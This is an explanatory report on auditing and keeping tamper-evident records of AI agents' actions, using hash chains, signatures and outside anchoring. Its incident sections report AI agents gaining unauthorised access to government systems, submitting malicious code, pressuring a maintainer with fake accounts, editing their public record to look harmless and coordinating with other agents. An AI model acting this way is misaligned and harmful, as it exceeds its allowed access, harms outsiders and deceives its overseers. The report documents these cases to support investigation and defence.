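# Internal Control and Record Retention for Actions Taken by AI Agents

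## What AI agents do and why their records matter

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools, with effects outside the conversation. Companies now use agents to pay invoices, change customer records and send messages in the company's name. When an agent makes a mistake, someone has to establish what it did and who is responsible, usually with little evidence beyond the records it left.

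Human organisations have always had this problem, and two bodies of law deal with it. One requires companies to maintain procedures against error and fraud, and requires larger listed companies to have an outside auditor report on some of those procedures. The main example is the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The other requires the parties to a lawsuit to preserve evidence. Neither was written with AI agents in mind, and some parts apply to them more easily than others.

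### How an agent acts, and what a run leaves behind

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent adds a program that gives the model a list of tools and runs the ones it selects. Suppose a clerk tells an agent to pay an invoice. The program sends the model that instruction along with descriptions of the tools, such as one that looks up a supplier and one that schedules a payment. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the values to use with it, such as the supplier's number. The program carries out the call in the accounting system and sends the result back to the model, which responds with the next call. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program stops the run. A run can take three steps or several hundred.

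The model never accesses the accounting system directly. Every action passes through ordinary software, which could record it in an agent log (the stored record of the run). Whether it does depends on whoever built and configured the software.

By default, three parties hold records of what an agent did, and each deletes them on its own schedule. The deployer, the company that puts the agent to work, holds whatever its own program saves. That may be little more than an error file, but in a well-configured system it includes the instructions, the tool calls and their results, human approvals, and any text in which the model reasoned about its next step. The model provider, the firm that runs the model, receives much of the same material, because a model usually keeps no memory between requests and the program has to resend the run's history each time, including tool results. How long the provider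 keeps those requests depends on its terms and the customer's contract. The tool's owner, which might be a bank, an email host or a government agency, sees only that a request arrived at a certain time under a certain account and that something changed. It cannot see the instruction behind the request, and if the agent used an employee's login, it often cannot tell the agent from the employee.

Investigators often cannot reconstruct what happened from these scattered traces. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a company's agent that looks up customer records, consults an outside service, and then writes and sends an email for a member of staff. A day later, the recipient complains that the email disclosed private information. They argue that in most deployed systems nobody can say with confidence what happened, whether the system complied with policy, or who or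 what was responsible, because the records often omit failed attempts, retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. *Auditable Agents* is a position paper in favour of building auditability into every agent, so it may overstate the problem, but its point about handoffs is hard to dispute. Responsibility in a real deployment runs from the user to the agent, to an add-on the agent picked, to a tool, to an outside service. If Agent A delegates a task to Agent B and the log records only B's call to the outside service, an investigator can identify B but cannot trace the task back to A.

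*NetSuite, AI agents and the new audit assurance gap* (Anthony, 2026) reports an interview with Josh Robinson, chief audit executive of the space-station builder Vast Space, from a conference organised by Workiva, which sells audit software. Robinson said that auditors could see human staff's judgement in handwritten notes, tick marks, email chains and Slack messages, and that all of this has now gone. That is too strong as a general claim, because an agent that logs every step leaves more records than most clerks do. But people produce notes and emails as they work together, even when nobody has planned for an audit, while an agent leaves only what someone set it up to store. Any record omitted from that set-up will be missing from every run.

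### Four terms

An internal control is a procedure an organisation uses to prevent or detect errors, fraud or unauthorised acts. One preventive control is a rule that an employee must telephone a supplier, on a number already on file, before anyone changes the supplier's bank details. Comparing the bank statement with the company's own books each month is a detective control. Sarbanes-Oxley mainly concerns internal control over financial reporting, which is meant to give reasonable assurance that published accounts are reliable.

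A retention period is the fixed time for which a law or policy requires an organisation to keep a record, whether or not there is a dispute. When the period ends, the organisation may normally delete the record, and storage costs and privacy rules often give it reason to.

Once a lawsuit is reasonably anticipated, a litigation hold suspends routine deletion, but only for material that bears on the dispute. The duty to preserve that material can arise before anyone has filed a claim, so a letter from a lawyer may be enough to trigger it.

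Spoliation is the destruction, alteration or loss of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. Deleting a file on schedule may be harmless before that duty arises but may be spoliation afterward. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a judge may do about spoliation of electronic material.

The first of these terms concerns running the business. A control works when it prevents a wrong payment, or when somebody catches the payment within the month. The other three concern evidence, meaning whether anyone will be able to prove what happened. A company can do well at one and badly at the other. It could keep a perfect record of an agent paying a fraudster every week for a year, or it could have sound controls and delete everything that would show they worked. An audit involves both, because an auditor has to look at records to know whether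 a control operated in practice.

### The Medicare portal breach

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how much can depend on one party's records. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to use published statistics to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that the model had difficulty finding the figures and took actions the company had not authorised. The model gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health scheme Medicare. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government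 website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates, which come from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent got into the portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, but OpenAI did not notice at the time. It began reviewing earlier runs after a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address for public tip-offs. Staff saw the message about a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the matter nine days after the email.

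The first notice came 83 days after the breach and 29 days after OpenAI had written the incident up. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but conceded that it should have told the affected parties much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) also reports Kwon agreeing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. The website's owner, whose server had carried out the agent's commands, might therefore never have known about the breach if OpenAI had not kept records of its runs. If the company had deleted traces after 30 days, this one would have been gone by 19 July, more than three weeks before the security team documented it, unless somebody had stopped the deletion.

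Although the runs had been kept, OpenAI gave differing accounts of what they contained. Its email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Its public statement, less than three weeks later, repeated that no individual patient records were involved but listed credentials and internal files among the things the model had retrieved. The review may have progressed by then, but the company whose agent had done the damage had still given Services Australia a wrong assurance about credentials, which matter a good deal to anyone securing a server.

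Outsiders had even less evidence, because as of 25 September neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, instead examined old copies of the site's code in the Internet Archive, which showed that the portal directed visitors to a guest entrance that required no login. The agent might therefore have done only what the site told it to do, and the files it supposedly wrote to the server might have been chart images that the portal generated for every visitor. OpenAI's fuller account, published three days later, is hard to reconcile with this explanation because it describes the model running commands and retrieving credentials. Still, a security journalist and a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre were unsure that week whether a hack had taken place, and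 a log could have resolved much of their doubt.

Third parties sometimes hold records of agent activity that nobody thought of as agent logs. Martin reports that the research lab Transluce used public records from the web-scanning site urlquery.net to show that agents had probed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two American sites in May and June. The techniques included SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into an ordinary query. Transluce linked the activity to OpenAI, which responded that much of it overlapped with cases already under review.

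In a separate case at the Victorian Department of Health, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. According to Gibson, OpenAI says it is unclear how open this information should have been, and that this depends on the agency's access policies. A complete log of the agents' steps would not answer that question, so an investigator also needs a record of what the agents had permission to do.

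OpenAI's retrospective review also involved a very large volume of records, covering billions of runs. In October the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the review, using around 7,000 dedicated processors and its own AI models to work through some 50 petabytes of data. By then it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Few deployers could search their logs on that scale, and logs that can't be searched are of little use.

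### An invented example: the $48,000 payment

In the Medicare breach, OpenAI had built the model, was running the agent and kept the log, so there was only one company to ask. In commercial use, different companies tend to have these roles, as in the following invented example.

A listed US company uses a payables agent to process supplier invoices. On day 0, a fraudster posing as a regular supplier emails the company, asking it to send future payments to a new bank account. The payables agent reads the email and asks a second agent, which an outside vendor operates as a service, to check the new details. The second agent replies that the details are correct. The payables agent then updates the supplier's record and pays a $48,000 invoice, due that day, to the new account.

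On day 20, the supplier's lawyer writes to the company to demand the money and ask how the bank details came to change. The vendor deletes its agent's traces after 30 days, so the company has ten days left to save them.

| Who holds it | What it holds |
|---|---|
| The company | The fraudulent email and the payables agent's log: the handoff, the reply, the changed supplier record, the payment |
| The outside vendor | The second agent's trace, showing what it checked and how, until day 30 |
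| The model providers | Requests and replies from both agents, for as long as their contracts provide |
| The bank | The payment instruction and the account that received the money |

A telephone call to the supplier on day 0 would probably have stopped the payment, and the failure to make one was a failure of internal control. By day 20 the money has gone, and the dispute is about what can be proved. The company's log shows that the second agent approved the new details, but not whether it compared them with anything. The trace most likely to show this is held by a firm the lawyer has not written to, and it is kept for less time than any other trace the company knows about.

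A judge, auditor or insurer sorting this out will first want to know what the two agents recorded, since nobody can preserve an entry that no system made. The next question is whether that record can be trusted, because the company's own staff may have been able to edit it in the 20 days before the letter came. The reviewer will also want to know who vouches for the controls around the payables agent, and what that person tested before signing. Other questions are how long, if at all, any law required the company or its vendor to keep these traces, and whether the letter on day 20 obliged the company to get the vendor's deletion stopped. If nobody stops it, the reviewer will have to decide what follows on day 31 for the company, which never held the lost evidence itself.

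## What a record of an agent's action must contain

An agent log holds only what someone set it up to store, so a company does better to decide first what a reviewer will have to determine, and then which entries the reviewer will need.

Nian and colleagues write that finding as a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

A record of an agent's action must contain five parts: the action under review (s); the context in which the agent took it (c); whether the action followed a stated policy, recorded as "comply" or "violate" (ν); the responsible person or component, or the chain of them (r); and whatever protects the record from alteration (σ). Each part needs its own kind of evidence, so there are five conditions, each with two measures.

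| Condition | What the reviewer asks | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all; share of the necessary details that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record shows; total length of the phases it misses |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | Share of rules that a reviewer can decide from the record; delay between a violation and the point at which the record reveals it |
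| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Strength of protection, on a four-step scale from none to digital signatures; time needed to check it |

A poor log could pass if each condition had only one measure. A log that records every database query but omits what the agent asked for and what came back includes every action but almost none of the detail. A log that covers nine out of ten phases may be missing anywhere from one step to a thousand.

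In the earlier work that Nian and colleagues surveyed, lifecycle coverage and evidence integrity were the most neglected conditions. They illustrate lifecycle coverage with their agent that emailed private customer information. Suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first draft, the agent reworded the email, and a member of staff approved the second version. If the log contains only the customer query and the sent email, a reviewer cannot tell a routine message from one the agent reworded to get past the check. A missing approval is also ambiguous, because it may mean that nobody approved the email or that the system never records approvals. Entries marking the start and end of every phase might distinguish these two cases, though Nian and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

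The other four conditions depend on evidence integrity, because even a complete log proves little if somebody could have rewritten it. Hash chains and digital signatures can expose only changes made after someone applies them, so signing a log on day 20 gives no assurance that it wasn't altered earlier.

To call a system auditable, the deployer also has to set a minimum score for each condition. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on how high these minimums should be, so two companies with very different logs could both claim to meet the definition.

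### The bank-detail change, field by field

Suppose the company in the $48,000 example requires a human to approve any change to a supplier's bank details before it takes effect. To decide whether the company followed this rule, a reviewer needs six fields from the record.

| Field | Entry for day 0 |
|---|---|
| What changed | The supplier's account number, old and new |
| When the change took effect | 10:04 |
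| What the approver approved | The same supplier and the same new number |
| When the approver approved it | 10:03 |
| Who approved it | The vendor's checking agent |
| Link between approval and change | A reference number that appears in both entries |

With all six, the case takes a minute to decide. The approval came before the change and matched it, but the company broke its own rule because an agent gave the approval.

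Without the approver's identity, the log still shows a matching approval one minute before the change. The company complied if a supervisor gave that approval but not if the vendor's agent did, and the log looks the same in both cases. The only accurate finding is therefore "undecidable", though a busy reviewer might well see the word "approved" and pass the change.

Nian and colleagues state the general result that if deciding whether a rule was followed requires a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can decide it from the record. An informal proof uses two possible histories that match in everything the log records and differ only in the missing field, so that one follows the rule and the other breaks it. Both produce the same log, so any way of reading it must give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for one of them.

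Logging more approvals does not help if the entries fail to identify the approver. Without that information, a company also cannot check compliance with other rules that depend on the approver's identity, such as a rule that nobody may approve their own request, or that only certain managers may approve changes affecting large payments.

The published proof is shorter, because Nian and colleagues define a rule as decidable only if the record contains every field the rule requires, and the proposition follows immediately. They say it is not a deep result. The definition is a little too strict. If the approval had been for a different account number, the company would have broken the rule no matter who approved it, and the reviewer would not need the approver's name. The missing field matters when everything else looks in order, as it tends to in a competent fraud. Evidence from outside the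 log, such as a supervisor's testimony, might also fill the gap, but the proposition concerns only what a reviewer can establish from the log alone.

The company has to write its rules first and derive the log's fields from them. It also has to give each agent its own identity. If the payables agent works under a supervisor's login, the "who approved it" field will contain the wrong name.

Nian and colleagues deal only with structural rules, which a program can check from recorded fields. Some rules cannot be checked this way. For example, a rule that an agent must not disclose anything that could identify a customer requires judgement about meaning, whatever fields are recorded.

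### Evidence on existing systems

It is harder to say how far real systems fall short. Nian and colleagues report scanning the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, with a program that looks for security flaws. The program produced 617 findings and rated 269 critical. Almost two thirds concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends them without checking.

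These security flaws are only an indirect measure of auditability. An attacker who can slip commands into a tool can also make the record of what "the agent" did misleading, but a project could have many such flaws and an excellent log, or none and no log at all. The raw count may also be too high. Only 134 of the 617 flaws fell in the highest confidence tier. When a later version of the same program scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it produced 680 findings, and automatic sorting dismissed 615 as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw gives its extensions wide privileges by design. The original scan makes it plausible that popular agent projects are insecure, but it doesn't show how many companies could reconstruct a disputed payment.

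Nian and colleagues also tested what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone and only the agents' final text survives, perhaps in an email or a ticket. Their method, implicit execution tracing, slightly shifts each agent's choice of words as it writes, in a pattern that depends on a key. An auditor who holds the keys can search the text for those patterns. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent.

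When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, attribution accuracy at the level of whole agents was 21.51 to 24.45 percent. This measure differs from the token figures, so the gap between them is not simply a fall in accuracy, but the result is still weak. Guessing at random among four to six agents would seem to do about as well. However, the rival methods scored between 0 and 4.17 percent, so the test is probably stricter than picking a name from a list.

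Even perfect attribution would be of little use for the $48,000 payment, because everyone already knows which agent sent the reply. The dispute is about what the agent compared the bank details with. If the reply does not mention a comparison, analyzing its wording will not reveal one. Someone would also have had to install the tracing before the run, and a company that planned that far ahead could have kept the log instead.

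All of this evidence comes from tools that the same research group built. The group examined no commercial deployments and has not yet measured all five conditions on a single working system. The framework is therefore more useful as a checklist than as an estimate of the problem's size.

### Replaying a run

A good log shows what an agent did, but an investigator may also want to know what it would have done with a clearer instruction or a different reply. Investigators can test ordinary software by running it again with the same inputs. This is less reliable with an agent, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same input can lead to a different tool call. The agent's environment also changes. A lookup of the supplier's record returned the real account number on day 0, but by day 20 it returns the fraudster's.

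To attempt a replay at all, a company has to have saved:

- the exact version of the model;
- the settings, including randomness, reasoning effort, the limit on steps and any safety filters;
- the full text that the program sent at each step, with system instructions and tool descriptions;
- the tool results as they came back at the time;
- any summary that replaced earlier parts of the run, along with the parts it replaced.

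The last item matters because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. In long runs, the program periodically has the model summarise its progress, and the model then continues from the summary alone. A mistake in the summary may therefore affect every later step.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, shows what can be learned from saved runs. In July 2026, AISI was running a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had internet access and some safety filters were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code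 to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so anyone relying on the public page alone would have seen an altered record.

The agent had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, generated a summary of the run up to the point just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They added between 0 and 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system, with no internet access, made up the tool results. They repeated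 this 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, and separately asked the model direct questions about the maintainer.

Mythos 5 attacked every time, even with all 16 clarifications in place. Yet with about four or more clarifications, it answered more than half the time, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question. It was clear in three models when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

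The replays make it unlikely that the incident was a simple misunderstanding, and they indicate that a clearer description of the maintainer would not have prevented it. Nobody could have learned this by reading the original log, however complete it was.

Replays are still experiments on an edited copy of the run. The model's natural summary used words like "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so the researchers first replaced these with neutral words. Models can also detect that a replay is artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of the main replay results for this reason. In a related test of 100 simulated scenarios, its reasoning included a statement in 89 percent of runs that the tool results were fabricated.

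That wider test also shows why the version number matters. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3 percent. The newer model more often suspected that it was in an alignment test, which may explain some of the difference. A company that replayed a Mythos 5 run on Mythos 5.1 would learn very little about the original run. The payables company could replay day 0 with the vendor's agent answering "not checked" to see whether its own agent would have paid anyway, but this would be useful only if the provider still offers the model version the company used.

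The saved text can also be wrong about the environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access to the open internet. A log of only the instructions would have been wrong about what the agent could reach, so the record also needs the actual network settings.

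Anthropic had trouble finding all the relevant runs as well. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts it believed might have involved internet access. This search missed a set that did, which staff found only while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation organisation. That set contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no further cases as serious. A field that accurately recorded each run's network access would have made the first search much easier.

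### Reasoning text as evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. If the payables agent wrote "the vendor has verified the account", that text is poor evidence that the agent relied on a verification, and no evidence that the vendor verified the account.

The AISI replays test this directly. Mythos 5 justified its attack by saying the maintainer was simulated, but changing the information behind that belief did not change the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues then asked the model whether the maintainer was real, and found 15 kinds of invalid argument in its answers. In 90 percent of answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of simulation, although many human developers keep such a file. In 12 percent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of simulation, although the year was 2026. Every invalid argument favoured the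 conclusion that let the agent carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training which rewards finished tasks may encourage it, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

The counts come from the model's answers to questions. A preliminary look at its reasoning text found similar patterns.

Reasoning text is also incomplete. In replays where a model attacked, it mentioned harm to real people or systems in its reasoning in only 11 to 57 percent of cases, depending on the model. In the other cases, an investigator cannot tell whether the possibility of harm played no part or the model did not write it down.

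Asking the agent afterwards is no better, because its answer can depend on when it is asked. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each turn of a replay, it said more often as the task went on that the maintainer was simulated, though no new evidence supported this.

Some logs contain only a summary of the model's reasoning, not the original text. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes a figure from AISI's technical report with reasoning labelled "summarised", in which the model plans to delay a comment from one fake account so that it will seem independent of another. For their later analysis, AISI's researchers obtained the full reasoning text from the developers, and made extra runs of two models to get it. A company without such access may have only a summary, and should record that the text is a summary.

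There is still a good case for keeping reasoning text. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot verify it, but also that they could not have understood the incident without it. The comment alone, for example, would not reveal that its delay was planned to deceive. A reviewer can check such a plan against the tool calls that followed, but the log may contain nothing to confirm an excuse. An excuse can also mislead its reader. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, an automated monitor would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Reviewers should therefore establish what the agent did from the tool calls before they read its stated reasons. Companies should not include reasoning text among the fields they use to decide whether an agent followed a rule.

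### Records split between companies

When work is delegated, the chain of responsibility is the hardest part of the record to complete. If a payables company passes bank details to a vendor, its log ends at the handoff and the vendor's begins there. Unless both logs carry the same reference number, a reviewer has to match entries by comparing times and guessing, which becomes unreliable when an agent sends hundreds of requests an hour.

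Existing tools help less here than elsewhere. Nian and colleagues describe their program Aegis, which checks each tool call before it runs and keeps a signed record. The record identifies the component that made the call and its session, but only part of the chain above that. Other researchers have proposed signed tokens that show who authorised an agent to act, but not what the agent then did.

Agents can also pass work along without a formal handoff. During the AISI tests, one agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. AISI could connect these runs because it held the records of all of them. If the runs had belonged to separate companies, each company's log would have made sense by itself but contained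 only part of the explanation. When one agent serves several users from a shared memory, material meant for one user can also turn up by accident in work for another.

Nian and colleagues describe an unsolved problem: how several companies that each hold part of a record could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the whole. AISI and Anthropic used a simpler arrangement. Under agreed terms, a few researchers at each organisation read the full transcripts, and a larger group read versions with sensitive details removed. AISI also shared transcripts with METR for an independent review. This worked between two organisations that both wanted an answer, but a vendor facing a $48,000 claim has less reason to cooperate. Privacy rules that limit how much personal data a company may keep or share can also give the vendor a defensible reason to refuse.

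A buyer has more leverage before it signs the contract. Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card", on which a vendor would state what its system records under each of the five conditions and what happens if logs are missing. In their example card, for Aegis, they acknowledge that the system has no built-in way to recover from missing logs. The buyer can also ask the vendor to include the important fields in each reply. If the vendor's agent had been required to return the source it checked, the time of the check and the account number it found, the payables company would have stored those details in its own log on day 0, and a blank source field might have stopped the payment.

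## Protecting agent logs against alteration

In the $48,000 dispute, the supplier's lawyer will ask how anyone can know that the payables company did not alter its own log before day 20. The company can answer easily, but only if it prepared before day 0.

### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a very different one. With a strong function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash.

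A hash-chained log stores a hash beside each entry and calculates it from that entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Each hash depends on the one before it, so the last hash depends on every entry in the log and on their order. The table shows a log of three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

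| i | Entry on day 0 | Stored hash | Hash after someone edits entry 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:03, vendor's agent approves the new account | a41f | 7c02 |
| 2 | 10:04, payables agent changes the supplier's account number | 09be | d8e3 |
| 3 | 10:06, payables agent pays $48,000 | e57d | 16a9 |

Suppose that on day 15 an administrator changes "vendor's agent" to "supervisor" in entry 1. A reviewer who recalculates the chain gets 7c02 for that entry, which doesn't match the stored hash, a41f. If the administrator has also replaced a41f with 7c02, the check fails at entry 2, because the hash stored there, 09be, was calculated from a41f. To hide the edit, the administrator has to recalculate every hash to the end of the log. A computer can do this quickly even for a long log, and the result passes every check. Only someone who kept a copy of the old final hash, e57d, can tell that the log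 has changed.

A bare chain also fails to reveal that entries are missing from the end, because a shortened chain is still valid. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which proposes a system for agents that work across organisations, reports a short test in which the agent's identity, the time and the tool were altered in a signed, chained log. The check detected each change at the altered entry, but it did not detect deletions from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should have been.

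### Signatures, trees, locked storage and outside copies

Digital signatures make the hash chain harder to rebuild. The logging system signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An administrator without the private key can recalculate the hashes but cannot produce new signatures. But if the company's administrators can use the key, they can rewrite the log and sign it again. Nian and colleagues put signed records at the top of their four-step scale for evidence integrity, which seems a little generous, because a company could earn the top mark for a log it can rewrite.

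A Merkle tree lets a company prove that one entry belongs to a log without handing over the rest. The system hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that entry 1 belongs to a log of four, the company supplies entry 1, the hash of entry 2, and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The reviewer calculates a root from these and checks that it matches the log's root. For 10,000 entries, the proof needs only 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. The payables company could therefore show the supplier's lawyer the three entries about the bank details without revealing what it pays anyone else.

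Write-once storage prevents files from being changed or deleted before a chosen date, while the other methods only reveal alterations. US record-keeping rules for securities brokers have long recognised write-once storage. It protects only records that have been saved to it, and only until the chosen date.

Outside anchoring can reveal that an administrator has rebuilt the whole chain. At regular intervals, the company sends its latest hash to a party it does not control, which records the hash with the date. If that party has held e57d since day 0, a log rewritten on day 15 will not match it. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' tool calls from a separate machine, only an outside anchor can expose a full rewrite by someone with privileged access. The anchor is a 32-byte hash, and nobody can read the log's contents from it.

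The anchor could go to a timestamping authority, a transparency log (a public list that its operator can add to but not quietly change) or a public blockchain. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) argue in *Agent Flight Recorder* that only the blockchain works when the parties haven't agreed beforehand on whom to trust. They also accept that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audit, and that a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor. Most commercial users probably don't need a blockchain. The payables company and its vendor, for example, could name a timestamping service in their contract.

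### Two designs and their costs

Agent Flight Recorder, published in September 2026, combines a hash chain, a Merkle tree for every 100 events and a blockchain anchor. Each event has eight fields, including the action the model proposed, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed, and which agent delegated the task. The record leaves out the model's reasoning text because that text varies between models and raises privacy problems, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. A company that wants to keep reasoning text could store it separately and put only its hash in the record.

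The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and counted how often each version of the system noticed.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an event | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapping the order | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
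| Keeping two versions of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed changes to the final event because there was no later event to reveal them. When there are two versions of a log, each is consistent on its own, so a reviewer can detect the deception only by comparing them with something outside both. The researchers chose the attacks themselves and ran each one once. They add that after an attacker has taken over the machine, detecting that the end of a log is missing still requires a copy kept elsewhere.

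The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds (millionths of a second) per event and stored 512 bytes. Plain logging took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the full system's totals as the overhead, which includes plain logging. Roughly one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the system was preparing an anchor.

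At the fees and prices the researchers assumed, anchoring 100,000 events in groups of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At those rates, anchoring hourly for a year would cost about $20 on the cheap network and $60,000 on Ethereum. Anchoring less often saves money but gives someone longer to rewrite the newest entries unnoticed. An hour's exposure would hardly matter in the $48,000 case, since nobody disputed the payment until day 20.

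Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people who run agents on their own computers have a right to a complete and verifiable record of what those agents did. His program, PunkGo, is the only component that can add to the log, and it uses a Merkle tree without a chain between entries. It took a median of 0.7 milliseconds to record an observation and about 1.3 milliseconds for other actions, and handled roughly 400 actions a second. Producing a proof from 10,000 entries took 19 milliseconds. Zhang found it impractical to test 100,000 entries, a number a busy company would soon reach, because the program reloads all the earlier hashes whenever it adds an entry.

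PunkGo's measured time is much longer than Agent Flight Recorder's, but it includes permission checks and database writes, and the two tests used different computers. The differences in what they record matter more. PunkGo does not log actions it refuses. In one test, five of 20 attempted actions were out of bounds, and none of the five appeared in the log. An investigator would want to see those attempts, and Zhang says users could optionally have the program record them. The agent also runs each command itself and reports the result to PunkGo, which checks the form of the report but not whether it is true.

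Zhang also assumes that nobody with full control of the computer will tamper with the log. This assumption is reasonable for someone keeping a record of their own agent's actions, but in a commercial dispute, the company that controls the computer is often the party under suspicion.

Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls. Most of that time probably went to sending the call to a separate service, searching it for signs of risk and applying the company's policies, rather than to logging. A run of 300 tool calls would take about two and a half seconds longer, while each response from the model typically takes between one and 30 seconds. Aegis also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), and a payables department would notice these false alarms before it noticed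 the delay.

These figures come from prototypes, and the two logging designs were each tested on a single machine, so the figures exclude the work of managing keys and running a separate log service for years. Even so, processing time is not a good reason to leave an agent's log unprotected.

### What a protected log cannot show

If the payables agent can reach the bank through a connection that bypasses the logging software, it can make a payment that leaves no entry, and the hash chain will still pass every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system does not try to guarantee completeness. It can reveal that a whole group of 100 events has disappeared, but not that one event never reached the recorder. They suggest running the recording software on secure hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they have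 not built such a version.

For payments, it helps more to use an older accounting method and compare the company's log with the bank's statement, which shows any payments missing from the log. This works only for actions that are also recorded elsewhere. If the vendor's agent skipped its check of the bank details, there may be no outside record to compare with the log.

An entry may also have been false from the start. If the vendor's agent wrote "account verified" without verifying anything, the hash chain will preserve that false statement. The chain still proves what the agent reported and when, so the vendor cannot change the entry later without detection. The company can reduce the risk of false entries by having the software that carries out each tool call write the entry, including the exact response, instead of relying on the agent's description.

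An anchor also does not preserve the log itself. If the company loses the entries, the 32 bytes held outside prove that a log existed but cannot restore it. To satisfy privacy rules, the *aiAuthZ* design clears a row's encrypted contents when its retention period ends but keeps the hashes, so the chain still verifies. If the vendor's system did this on day 30, the vendor would have an unbroken chain but could not show what its agent had checked.

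Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it does not prescribe cryptographic protection for those records.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

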